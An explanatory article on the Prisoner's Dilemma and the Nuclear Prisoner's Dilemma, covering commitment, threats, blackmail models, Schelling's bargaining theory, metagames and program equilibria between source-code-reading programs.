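# Commitment and Threats in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

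## What are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the most familiar examples in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each of its two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third action, Nuke, which ruins both players if either chooses it. It is a newer and more specialised puzzle about threats, and comes from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose.

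The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the prison story for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor settles for token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both serve more time if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

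The game is slightly older than the story about prisoners that gave it its name. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, who read a draft of the Rand report, replied that play over a hundred linked rounds does not show what would be rational in a single one. His distinction matters here because this section concerns a game played once, by players who cannot reward or punish each other in later rounds.

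### The standard game

The two players are the Baron and the Countess. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, by that player's own standards. Each cell below lists the Baron's payoff first and the Countess's second.

| Baron's choice (down), Countess's choice (across) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
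| **Cooperate** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **Defect** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

These numbers are conventional. Hofstadter (1985) used the same amounts, in dollars, in a thought experiment where two strangers must each telegraph a single word to a fictitious institute. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and anyone who cooperates alone gets nothing.

If the Countess cooperates, the Baron gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore *strictly dominates* cooperating, which means that it is better against every action the other player might take. The table is symmetric, so the Countess can reason the same way about him.

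The Baron needs to know only his own payoffs for this argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. He does not need an opinion about whether the Countess is rational or what she wants. The argument works for any payoffs, whatever their sizes, as long as exploiting the other player beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and mutual defection beats being exploited (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). The sizes do affect whether the players could improve on cooperating by taking turns exploiting each other. Here they could not, because taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

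A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. The dilemma is that mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players prefer the (3, 3) of mutual cooperation to the (1, 1) of mutual defection.

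A player's *security level* is the highest payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other does. Cooperating guarantees the Baron only 0, because the Countess may defect, while defecting guarantees him 1. His security level is therefore 1, and so is hers. In this game the security level equals the equilibrium payoff, which leaves little room for coercion, because the Countess can always get at least 1 by defecting, whatever the Baron has sworn to do.

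### Adding the Nuke button

Now give each player a button. If either presses it, both get −100, whatever the other has chosen.

| Baron's choice (down), Countess's choice (across) | Cooperate | Defect | Nuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (−100, −100) |
| **Defect** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (−100, −100) |
| **Nuke** | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) |

The four cells in the upper left are the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so the Baron still does best by defecting if the Countess cooperates or defects. If she presses Nuke, he gets −100 whatever he does. Defecting is therefore only *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better. Pressing Nuke gives him the same payoff as the other two actions if the Countess also presses it, and a lower payoff than either if she doesn't.

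Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets 0 by cooperating or −100 by pressing Nuke, instead of 1. The second equilibrium is for both players to press Nuke. If the Countess presses it, the Baron does no better by choosing another action, and the same is true for her if he presses it. If only one player presses Nuke, that player would do better to stop. Against a defector, for example, they would get 1 by defecting too. No other pair of actions is an equilibrium, and allowing the players to randomise does not add any.

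The equilibrium at (Nuke, Nuke) is fragile because it requires each player to be certain that the other will press the button. If the Baron thinks there is even a small chance that the Countess will do something else, defecting is strictly better for him than pressing. Two players who choose simultaneously and cannot commit beforehand therefore have good reason to play as if the button did not exist.

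The Nuke button lowers each player's security level, the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does, from 1 to −100. Defecting used to guarantee the Countess at least 1, but now the Baron can bring her down to −100 whatever she chooses, and she can do the same to him. Cooperating, defecting and pressing Nuke all have this same worst case, so a player who cares only about the worst case has no reason to prefer one to another.

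This effect comes from the size of the new payoff, not merely from adding a third action. Game theorists also study an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can choose a third action that gives both the same fixed payoff. In that game the action represents walking away, and its payoff lies between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation (2, say, on the numbers above). Walking away is then the best reply to a defector, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Because either player can always walk away, the security level rises from 1 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Orbell and Dawes in which people who had this option earned more on average than people playing without it. Unlike walking away, which protects the player who can do it, pressing the Nuke button leaves both players with −100.

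### Where the game comes from

Stuart Armstrong described the game in March 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for essays on rationality and decision theory. The Baron, the Countess and the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 come from his post. He set the payoff for Nuke at minus infinity. Armstrong credited the example and the post's method of modelling blackmail to the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and presented his post as a retelling.

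Yudkowsky's own statement of the game, under the name "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma", circulates second-hand. The LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (12 May 2025) quotes it at length to dispute it. The post gives no link or date for the original, only the remark that Yudkowsky wrote it "in a place where I can't ask a follow-up question". The quoted passage gives a payoff only for Nuke, −100 for each player. The three-by-three table above combines that payoff with Armstrong's four.

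A finite payoff for Nuke is better than minus infinity when players are uncertain. With minus infinity, a one-in-a-million risk of Nuke is as bad, on average, as a certainty of it, so a player can't weigh a small risk against a large one. With −100, a small risk of disaster is important but isn't the only thing that counts. Suppose both players defect, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the Baron presses the button instead. The Countess's average payoff is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, slightly less than the 0 she would get from being exploited for certain.

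Yudkowsky also specified who the players are, which Armstrong's table alone does not do. They are either programs that can read each other's source code or political actors with a record of doing what they say. In both cases, a player can know how the other will respond to various actions. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) had already studied the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code.

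The idea of extorting someone with a weapon that would also destroy its owner is older than either version. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb that could blow up the island. The owner forces the other to toil for him by threatening to set it off. The only limit on his power is that he must leave his victim's life worth living, since otherwise the victim would gain nothing by giving in. In the Baron's game, the corresponding limit is −100.

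### Commitments, threats and warnings

The rest of the analysis depends on what a player says or plans before choosing, which neither table shows. A *tactic* is a conditional plan that specifies a reply to each action the other player might take. "Cooperate if she cooperates, defect if she defects" is one of the Baron's four tactics in the two-action game. With the button, he has three possible replies to each of three actions, so he has 27 tactics.

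A tactic is worth announcing only if the other player believes it, and commitment can make it believable. A *commitment* is a plan that a player fixes in advance and will carry out even when doing so has become worse for them. Under the tactic just mentioned, if the Countess cooperates, the Baron has to accept 3 points when he could get 5 by defecting. Keeping a friendly promise can therefore take commitment, just as carrying out a threat does, though the Baron gives up 2 points by keeping this promise and 101 by pressing Nuke when he could have settled for mutual defection.

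Armstrong's readers questioned whether anybody can make such commitments. In the thread that contains *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond to blackmail?*, one commenter observed that a Baron who can commit to a terrible act never has to perform it, so it doesn't matter how much the act would hurt him. Another replied that it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do, and that assuming the Baron can do this skips most of the difficulty, especially in the version with nukes. The objection is a good one when the players are humans who can offer only their word, but it is weaker in Yudkowsky's setting, where readable code or a long record gives the other side evidence of what a player will do.

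The *default* is what would happen if neither player tried to influence the other, and it is the baseline for judging who has gained. In these games it is usually mutual defection, which gives each player one point (1, 1). Compared with that default, a Countess who ends up with 0 has lost one point, and a Baron who ends up with 5 has gained four.

Parfit gives the most useful definitions of a threat and a warning. Both take the form "I shall do X unless you do Y". The sentence is a *warning* if doing X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker, and a *threat* if doing X would be worse for both. Using the payoffs in the table, suppose the Baron tells the Countess, "I shall defect unless you cooperate." If they both defect, she gets 1 instead of the 5 she would have had if he had cooperated, but he gets 1 instead of 0. This is a warning, and he needs no special resolve to act on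 it. Suppose he says instead, "I shall press Nuke unless you cooperate." If she defects and he presses Nuke, they each get −100 instead of the 1 they would have had if he had defected. This is a threat, and carrying it out after she defects would make him worse off.

So no one gains by pressing Nuke, since every outcome that involves it is the worst in the table for both players. Two people choosing simultaneously would not press it. But suppose the Countess is convinced that the Baron has committed himself to defect if she cooperates and to press Nuke if she doesn't. She then gets 0 if she cooperates and −100 if she doesn't, so she cooperates and he gets 5. The threat has moved the outcome from (1, 1) to (5, 0) without anyone pressing Nuke.

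## How does a commitment made in advance change what the other player does?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that in many conflicts a player does better with fewer options, provided the other player learns of this limit in time. A player who can no longer back down leaves the other to choose between giving way and an outcome that both dislike. Schelling had set out the core of the argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the book's second chapter. He recalled in a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding text of game theory.

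In one of his examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller would accept that price if he thought he couldn't get more. If the buyer just says he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can work this out, so he accepts $16,000 and the buyer never has to pay the forfeit.

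The bet gives the buyer only a worse result in some possible situations. Schelling defined this kind of move as one in which a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of his own payoffs. The table below adapts one of his numerical examples to the Baron and the Countess. She chooses left or right, then he chooses top or bottom.

| Baron's reply (down), Countess's choice (across) | Left | Right |
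|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (2, 5) | (1, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (0, 1) | (5, 2) |

If the Baron can reply freely, he answers left with top and right with bottom. The Countess gets 5 from left and 2 from right, so she picks left and he gets 2. If, before she moves, he attaches a penalty of 5 to playing top, then top would give him −3 or −4, so he will play bottom whatever she does. She now gets 1 from left and 2 from right, so she picks right, and his payoff rises from 2 to 5.

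This commitment is *unconditional* because it fixes an action. Schelling treated it as equivalent to moving first. A *conditional* commitment fixes how the Baron will respond to the Countess's move, so his action stays open until he knows what she has done. It can work only if she moves first, or if she can be made to announce her move in advance and keep to it.

### What a commitment needs

A commitment has to bind the player who makes it, and many contracts bind less tightly than they seem to. Schelling pointed out that in the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party would gain by accepting, since otherwise the house would sell at $16,000 and the buyer would owe no forfeit. The buyer could make this harder by placing the same bet with many people, because the seller would have to track them all down. The buyer might also send an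 agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

A physical commitment cannot be renegotiated. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the second driver realises this, the second has to yield because only he can still prevent a collision. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times.

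The other player also has to see the commitment. A union can stake its reputation on refusing any wage below $2, but only if outsiders will learn both what it demanded and what it accepted. The target can sometimes exploit this by avoiding seeing the commitment. Schelling described a motorist who deliberately avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. The policeman has to ticket a driver who sees his signals and ignores them, but he has little reason to ticket one who just seems stupid.

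The other player may see a commitment without believing it. Schelling observed that a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The easiest way to be believed is to make the claim true. For example, union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members to demand $2, until the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. The employer can see that the leaders have given up some control over their members.

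Finally, the other player must still be able to respond. If the Countess has already acted, or has bound herself to an action, the Baron's commitment cannot change her choice and only obliges him to carry out his side. People who expect pressure can therefore protect themselves by giving up the power to change course. Yale did not let its instructors change a course grade once they had recorded it, so students had nothing to gain by threatening them. Time locks on bank vaults work the same way. When both sides bind themselves at once, neither knowing what the other has done, they can get stuck in incompatible positions.

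Schelling's critics have asked what binds a player who has no bet, board or lock to hold him to his commitment. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that nuclear deterrence works only if each side follows a strategy that a purely self-interested player could not defend as rational, and expects something similar of its adversary. He quotes an early reviewer, Anatol Rapoport, who thought that Schelling's book should not be judged as a contribution to game theory as game theorists understand it. The criticism is strong for a player who has only his resolve to rely on, but much weaker for the house buyer. Once he has made the bet, refusing a price of $17,000 is the better choice for him, and ordinary game theory predicts that he will refuse.

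### The Baron's four tactics

Unconditional commitments don't help the Baron in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If he commits to cooperating, the Countess defects and he gets 0. If he commits to defecting, she also defects and they each get 1, as they would have without any commitment. To do better, he has to make his action depend on hers.

This changes the game, because when both players choose without seeing the other's choice, he has nothing to react to. For his tactic to work, she needs to know it before she acts, and he needs to know her action before he settles his own. This can happen if she moves first where he can see her action, or if each can predict the other, as two programs might by reading each other's code.

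The table sets out his four tactics, under the names that Armstrong gave them.

| Baron's tactic | His reply if she cooperates | His reply if she defects | Her payoff from cooperating | Her payoff from defecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copycat** | Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 1 | She cooperates: (3, 3) |
| **Contrarian** | Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 5 | She defects: (0, 5) |
| **Trusting soul** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 | She defects: (0, 5) |
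| **Bastard** | Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 | She defects: (1, 1) |

Trusting soul and bastard are the unconditional commitments to cooperate and to defect. Contrarian is worse than making no commitment, because it rewards her for defecting and punishes her for cooperating. Copycat is the only one of the four that makes cooperation her better choice. She would still prefer to defect against a cooperator and get 5, but copycat leaves only (3, 3) and (1, 1) as possible outcomes. She therefore cooperates, and the Baron gets 3 instead of 1.

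Copycat's reply to defection is only a warning, because the Baron would want to defect then anyway. His promise to cooperate with a cooperator does require commitment. In Schelling's terms, he needs a penalty of more than 2 for breaking that promise. With a penalty of 3, defecting against a cooperator would bring him 2, which is less than the 3 he would get by keeping his word.

The penalty alone is not enough if the players choose simultaneously, because the Countess's own payoffs have not changed and defecting is still her dominant choice. Schelling wrote that, in a game with this structure, only a pair of promises can be effective when the players choose simultaneously. When they take turns, the second mover must be able to make a promise that is conditional on what the first mover does.

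### Howard's metagames

Copycat is not in the original table, which contains only "cooperate" and "defect". Schelling showed how to write commitments into a larger table as ordinary strategies. In the game of left and right above, suppose the Baron can bind himself to top, bind himself to bottom, or stay free, and then choose one of four ways of replying to the Countess. This gives him twelve strategies. She has eight, because she can choose left or right separately for each of the three things he might have done. Schelling struck out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. He got the same answer as he had by reasoning through the moves, which is that the Baron binds himself to bottom and the Countess goes right.

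He thought little could be learned this way. The enlarged table records what each player gets but omits the timing, the messages and the means of enforcement. It also grows very quickly. He calculated that a game with three actions per player and a few opportunities to commit would need more than a googol (10^100) columns.

Nigel Howard's *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) took the enlargement further with a theory of *metagames*, in which players choose plans for reacting to each other instead of choosing actions directly. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory shows how many layers of reaction the players need before cooperation becomes stable. In the preface he added in 1980, Schelling named Howard as one of the few game theorists who had not stayed at the mathematical frontier of the subject.

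In the first metagame, the Baron picks one of his four tactics at the same time as the Countess picks an action. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If she cooperates, his best tactics are those that answer cooperation with defection, and against either of them she would rather defect. Copycat fails here because the Baron takes her action as given when he chooses his tactic, so if she cooperates, he would switch from copycat to bastard and get 5.

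In the second metagame, the Countess reacts to the Baron's tactic. Her plan specifies an action against each of his four tactics, so she has sixteen plans to choose from. Suppose she cooperates with copycat and defects against everything else. The Baron then gets 3 from copycat, 1 from bastard and 0 from the other two, so he has no reason to abandon copycat. The Countess has no reason to change either, because defecting against copycat would reduce her payoff from 3 to 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore now an equilibrium. Of the three equilibria, two lead to (3, 3), and the third is the old (1, 1), in which the Baron plays bastard and the Countess defects whatever his tactic.

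The obvious objection is that the metagame is a different game. Two prisoners in separate cells cannot react to each other's tactics, and writing down a larger table doesn't let them. The result applies to players who can detect one another's plans. Even for them, the metagame has both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and nothing in it determines which they will reach.

### How the Baron chooses a tactic

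Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) gives a procedure that settles on one outcome. It is his account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. In its example, the Baron blackmails the Countess over their affair. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet or refuse, and he can reveal the affair or stay silent.

| Baron's choice (down), Countess's choice (across) | Pay | Not pay |
|---|---|---|
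| **Reveal** | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| **Silent** | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

Revealing the affair hurts the Baron as much as it hurts the Countess. He again has four tactics, since he can reveal or stay silent in response to each of her two choices. To compare them, he has to predict what she will do, but she is also trying to predict him, so the reasoning could continue forever. The model avoids this by having the Baron assume, whenever he considers a tactic, that the Countess knows he has adopted it and treats it as fixed. He can then predict her choice easily, because she only has to compare her payoffs from two options.

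He works out how she would respond to each of his four tactics. She won't pay if he always stays silent, always reveals, or reveals only when she pays. They get (−100, −100) if he always reveals and (0, 0) in the other two cases. If he stays silent when she pays and reveals when she doesn't, she pays, because −10 is better than −100. This tactic gives him 10, the most of any, so he adopts it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same procedure leads him to choose copycat from the table of four tactics. If he also has the button, he can find the tactic that uses Nuke to extract 5.

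According to Armstrong, this works only if the Baron decides after the Countess, so that he can react to her and she can't react to him. He must also be able to commit to a tactic, and she must find the commitment plausible. These requirements are close to Schelling's. When the players are programs, they must exchange source code, the Baron's program must assume that the Countess's treats his tactic as a fixed fact, and hers must actually do so.

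A player in this position has what Yudkowsky called a *superior epistemic vantage*. The Baron considers how the Countess would respond to each of his possible tactics, and she has no corresponding plan that he must respond to. Despite the name, he need not know more than she does. She may know his tactic perfectly, and she gives in because she knows it.

Armstrong points out the same structure in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A being called Omega predicts your choice and puts a million pounds in a box only if it foresees that you will take that box and leave a second one behind. Because Omega's tactic depends on your choice and you have no tactic that depends on Omega's, you can only accept its rule and choose.

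Two players cannot both hold this position over each other. Suppose the Baron is right that the Countess will take his tactic as given and find her best reply. For her to hold the same position over him, he would have to take her plan as given and find his best reply. Each would then be adjusting to the other, so neither the tactic nor the plan would be fixed. If he says that he will reveal the affair if she refuses to pay or tries to stop him from blackmailing her, and she says that she will never pay if he blackmails her or tells anyone, at most one of them can be right to expect the other to adapt.

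Armstrong first argued this by pointing out that two such programs would run each other forever. He later replaced that argument because an endless loop rules out only certain naive programs, while the contradiction is more general. He also warned that his version is simplified. The Countess may wonder what would happen if the Baron chose differently, as long as they both know that her speculation will never affect her decision.

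Armstrong gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke, who threatens to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. If the Archduke has the same advantage over the Baron that the Baron has over the Countess, the Baron treats the Archduke's tactic as fixed and leaves her alone.

The procedure does not explain why the Countess should be the one who adapts. One commenter on the post held that whoever commits first wins, because the other player must then respond to a commitment that is already fixed. Another replied that "first" means nothing for a program, whose code already determines how it will respond to any commitment it learns about. If so, a Countess who gives in was built to do so before she met the Baron. Armstrong's pseudocode fits this view, since the Baron's program begins by checking whether the Countess's program would accept his behaviour as fixed, and the procedure covers only the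 case in which it would.

### Exploiting the Countess without Nuke

Copycat is the best of the Baron's four tactics, but he can do better if he can randomise. Copycat gives the Countess 3 for cooperating, when she would cooperate for anything above the 1 she gets by defecting. Schelling noted that offering more than necessary is a problem only for promises. A threat that works never has to be carried out, however large it is, but a player has to keep a promise that works, so any excess is wasted. When a favour is too large and cannot be divided, he suggested promising a chance of it.

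So let the Baron commit to a modified copycat. If the Countess defects, he defects. If she cooperates, he defects with probability *p* and cooperates the rest of the time. Her average payoff from cooperating is

3 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 3 − 3*p*.

Defecting gives her 1. She prefers to cooperate as long as 3 − 3*p* is greater than 1, which means as long as *p* is less than 2/3. When she cooperates, the Baron's average payoff is

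3 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* = 3 + 2*p*.

His payoff rises with *p*, so he sets *p* as high as he can without losing her cooperation. She would be indifferent at exactly 2/3, so he chooses a value just below it. She then gets slightly more than 1, and he gets almost 13/3, or about 4.33. If *p* is 0.66, for example, he gets 4.32 and she gets 1.02.

Schelling worked out a promise of the same kind in a different game. Without randomising, the player who commits can get at most 2. If that player instead promises the other a favourable outcome with a probability of just over one quarter, and threatens an unfavourable one otherwise, the committing player gets almost 2.75 and the other gets slightly more than the 1 they would get by refusing.

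In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the Baron can average at most 13/3 against a Countess who replies in her own interest. She can guarantee herself an average of 1, her security level, so she will get at least that much whatever tactic he chooses. The best mix of outcomes for him that still gives her 1 is (3, 3) one third of the time and (5, 0) two thirds of the time. This mix gives him 13/3, the limit that the modified copycat approaches.

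This tactic is an *offer*, a conditional plan that leaves both players better off than the default of (1, 1) if she accepts it. It contains no threat, because if she defects, he defects, as he would have done anyway. But nearly all of the gain goes to him. Moving from copycat to *p* = 0.66 lowers her payoff by 1.98 and raises his by 1.32, so the exploitation also reduces their combined payoff.

The tactic is harder to use than copycat. The Countess cannot tell from a single defection whether the Baron followed his plan or broke his promise. Schelling observed that an enforceable promise requires some way of detecting a breach, which here would mean a public lottery or a program whose code she can read. The tactic is also fragile, because at *p* = 0.66 she gains only 0.02 by cooperating. A slight misjudgement or irritation at the terms could lead her to defect and leave him with 1. Schelling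 allowed for this in the house sale, where the buyer's bet works unless the seller is angry enough to withhold the house out of spite. A cautious Baron might settle for *p* = 0.5, which gives him 4 and her 1.5.

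## How does the threat to press Nuke work, and on whom?

In the ordinary game, the Baron has to leave the Countess an average of at least 1. The Nuke button removes this minimum. He can commit to defecting if she cooperates and pressing Nuke if she does anything else, a tactic Armstrong called *nuclear blackmail*.

She then does best by cooperating and being exploited, because defecting or pressing Nuke herself would leave her with −100. The outcome is (5, 0).

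### The tactic and its alternatives

Armstrong's post gives the Baron nine tactics instead of 27, because the Baron's answer to Nuke never changes a payoff. The 27 tactics therefore fall into nine groups of three, one group for each way of answering cooperation and defection. Each row below stands for one group.

| His reply if she cooperates | His reply if she defects | Her payoff from cooperating | Her payoff from defecting | Result |
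|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| Cooperate | Nuke | 3 | −100 | (3, 3) |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| **Defect** | **Nuke** | **0** | **−100** | **(5, 0)** |
| Nuke | Cooperate | −100 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| Nuke | Defect | −100 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Nuke | Nuke | −100 | −100 | (−100, −100) |

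Nuclear blackmail is the only row in which the Baron gets 5, his highest payoff in the game, so he can't gain by randomising as he did with copycat. In the third row he also threatens to press Nuke, but he cooperates if the Countess does. This gets him 3, the same as copycat, so if he only wants mutual cooperation and she replies in her own interest, the button doesn't help him.

Without the button, his best average was just under 13/3, or about 4.33, and she got slightly more than 1. With it, he gets 5 and she gets 0, so their combined payoff falls from 16/3 to 5. A milder button would bring him less. If pressing it gave each player 0.5, for example, she would refuse any plan that left her with less. He would have to cooperate about one time in six to keep her cooperating, and he would average about 4.67.

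The threat is also less fragile than the modified copycat. A little irritation could lead the Countess to defect under the modified copycat, whereas under nuclear blackmail she loses 100 if she refuses.

### Why a free Baron would not press the button

Suppose the Baron has announced his threat but has not bound himself to it. The Countess moves first and defects. He can then cooperate and get 0, defect and get 1, or press Nuke and get −100, so he defects. If she can foresee this, the threat gives her no reason to cooperate, and they end at (1, 1).

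A Nash equilibrium can include such a threat. Suppose she plans to cooperate and he plans nuclear blackmail. He gets 5 and cannot do better, and because she cooperates, he never has to carry out the part of his plan that would hurt him. She gets 0, and would get −100 if she changed her action while his plan stayed fixed. Neither gains by changing alone, so the two plans are an equilibrium.

*Subgame perfection*, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, is a stricter test. It requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. The Baron's best reply is to defect whether she cooperates or defects, so a plan to press Nuke after she defects fails the test. She therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she defects. Every subgame perfect equilibrium of this version leads to (1, 1).

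Theorists of nuclear deterrence have argued over the same difficulty. The review article *Deterrence theory* (2010) describes a standard model in which a challenger decides whether to attack, and a defender who is attacked then either concedes or fights. Both consider fighting the worst outcome. In one Nash equilibrium, the challenger does not attack because the defender would fight. But after an attack, the defender does better by conceding, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the challenger to attack and the defender to concede.

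One response, which the review attributes to Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour and also favours, is to count a threat as credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out. Some states may prefer fighting to backing down. The Baron's threat is not credible by this standard, because his payoffs already include everything he cares about, and they put pressing Nuke 101 points below accepting mutual defection. A Baron who enjoyed revenge enough to press the button would have different payoffs, and so would be playing a different game.

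### Making the threat binding

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, describes threats as inherently implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. To get around this, the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. In Ellsberg's view, Hitler didn't just appear irrational but actually was.

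The strength of the commitment the Baron needs can be measured by the penalty he would face for breaking it. If the Countess defects, he gets 1 by defecting and −100 by pressing Nuke, so the penalty for not pressing must be more than 101. A penalty of 102, for example, would reduce his payoff from defecting to −101, and he would rather press the button. Copycat needs a penalty of only a little over 2. Nuclear blackmail requires no promise, since the Baron's reply to cooperation is the one he would choose anyway.

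Once the penalty is in place, the threat satisfies subgame perfection. The game now begins with the Baron deciding whether to bind himself. If he does, pressing Nuke is his best reply to defection, so she cooperates and he gets 5. He would get only 1 otherwise, so he binds himself.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a similar case. Two sides in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5; if only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1; if neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he considers most reasonable, each side has a 20 per cent chance of escalating, so the chance of disaster is 4 per cent and each side averages −0.2. But if one side first makes itself unable to back down when the other escalates, the other side gives way and the committed side gets 1.

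The credibility objection therefore defeats a bare announcement but not a commitment that really binds. Whether a commitment binds is a question of fact, and the Baron's has a weakness. Schelling pointed out that after a threat has failed but before it is carried out, both sides want to undo it. If the Countess defects, she and the Baron stand to lose 101 each. If payoffs could be transferred like money, they could jointly offer whoever holds the forfeit up to 202 to release the Baron, much as the house seller could buy out the buyer's bet.

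Reputation can take the place of a forfeit if the Baron expects to make more threats later. Schelling noted that a player can stake his reputation on a threat only if present and future dealings are connected. Suppose that each later victim who gives in brings the Baron 5 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. Pressing Nuke today lowers his payoff by 101, so it is worthwhile only if it preserves at least 26 such successes. A Baron who expects that many victims may even have a motive to press it against a rock, as an example to the others. Schelling advised breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can bear to carry out the first few punishments and the victim learns to expect the rest, but this is hard to do with a single button that ruins both players.

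The Baron can also make his threat automatic, so that he no longer decides whether to carry it out. Slantchev's extreme case is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which responds to a nuclear explosion without any human choice. The Soviets build the device but fail to tell the Americans about it. A program that the Countess can read avoids that mistake, because she can see the threat in the same text that carries it out.

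### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the standard account of commitment by readable code. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces games of this kind back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. For the Prisoner's Dilemma he proposed this program:

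```
IF the other program is identical to this one, cooperate
ELSE defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate, even though they play the game only once. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither can gain by switching, so the two copies form a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

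He then proved more generally that any payoffs the players can produce by their choice of actions, randomised or not, can arise in a program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least their *threat point*. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as they can. In these two games, it equals the security level. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems* because the original, about infinitely repeated games, was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

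The proof adapts the program above. For a given target outcome, both players submit a program that plays its part in that outcome if the other program is a copy. Otherwise, it holds the other player down to their threat-point payoff. The target outcome gives each player at least that much, so neither gains by submitting a different program.

In Tennenholtz's theorem, the players randomise independently, with no shared coin toss to coordinate them. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with extending the theorem to coordinated play. The restriction to independent randomising matters little for the Baron, because only he has to randomise for his exploitative mix of one-third cooperation and two-thirds defection.

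In the ordinary game, both threat points are 1. The theorem therefore allows (3, 3), (1, 1) and (13/3, 1), the limiting case of the Baron's modified copycat, but excludes (5, 0). Adding Nuke lowers both threat points to −100, so every outcome in the table meets the condition.

### Two programs that sustain exploitation

The two players can reach (5, 0) by submitting the same text. Each copy is labeled with the player it acts for, so the two copies can produce different actions.

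```
IF the other program is identical to this one
    as the Baron: defect
    as the Countess: cooperate
ELSE press Nuke
```

When both submit it, the Baron's program defects, the Countess's cooperates, and they get (5, 0). The Baron has no reason to change, because he already has the highest payoff in the game, and any other program would give him −100. If the Countess submits any other program, such as one that always defects, the texts no longer match, his program presses Nuke, and she gets −100 instead of 0. So both are making their best reply, and (5, 0) is a program equilibrium.

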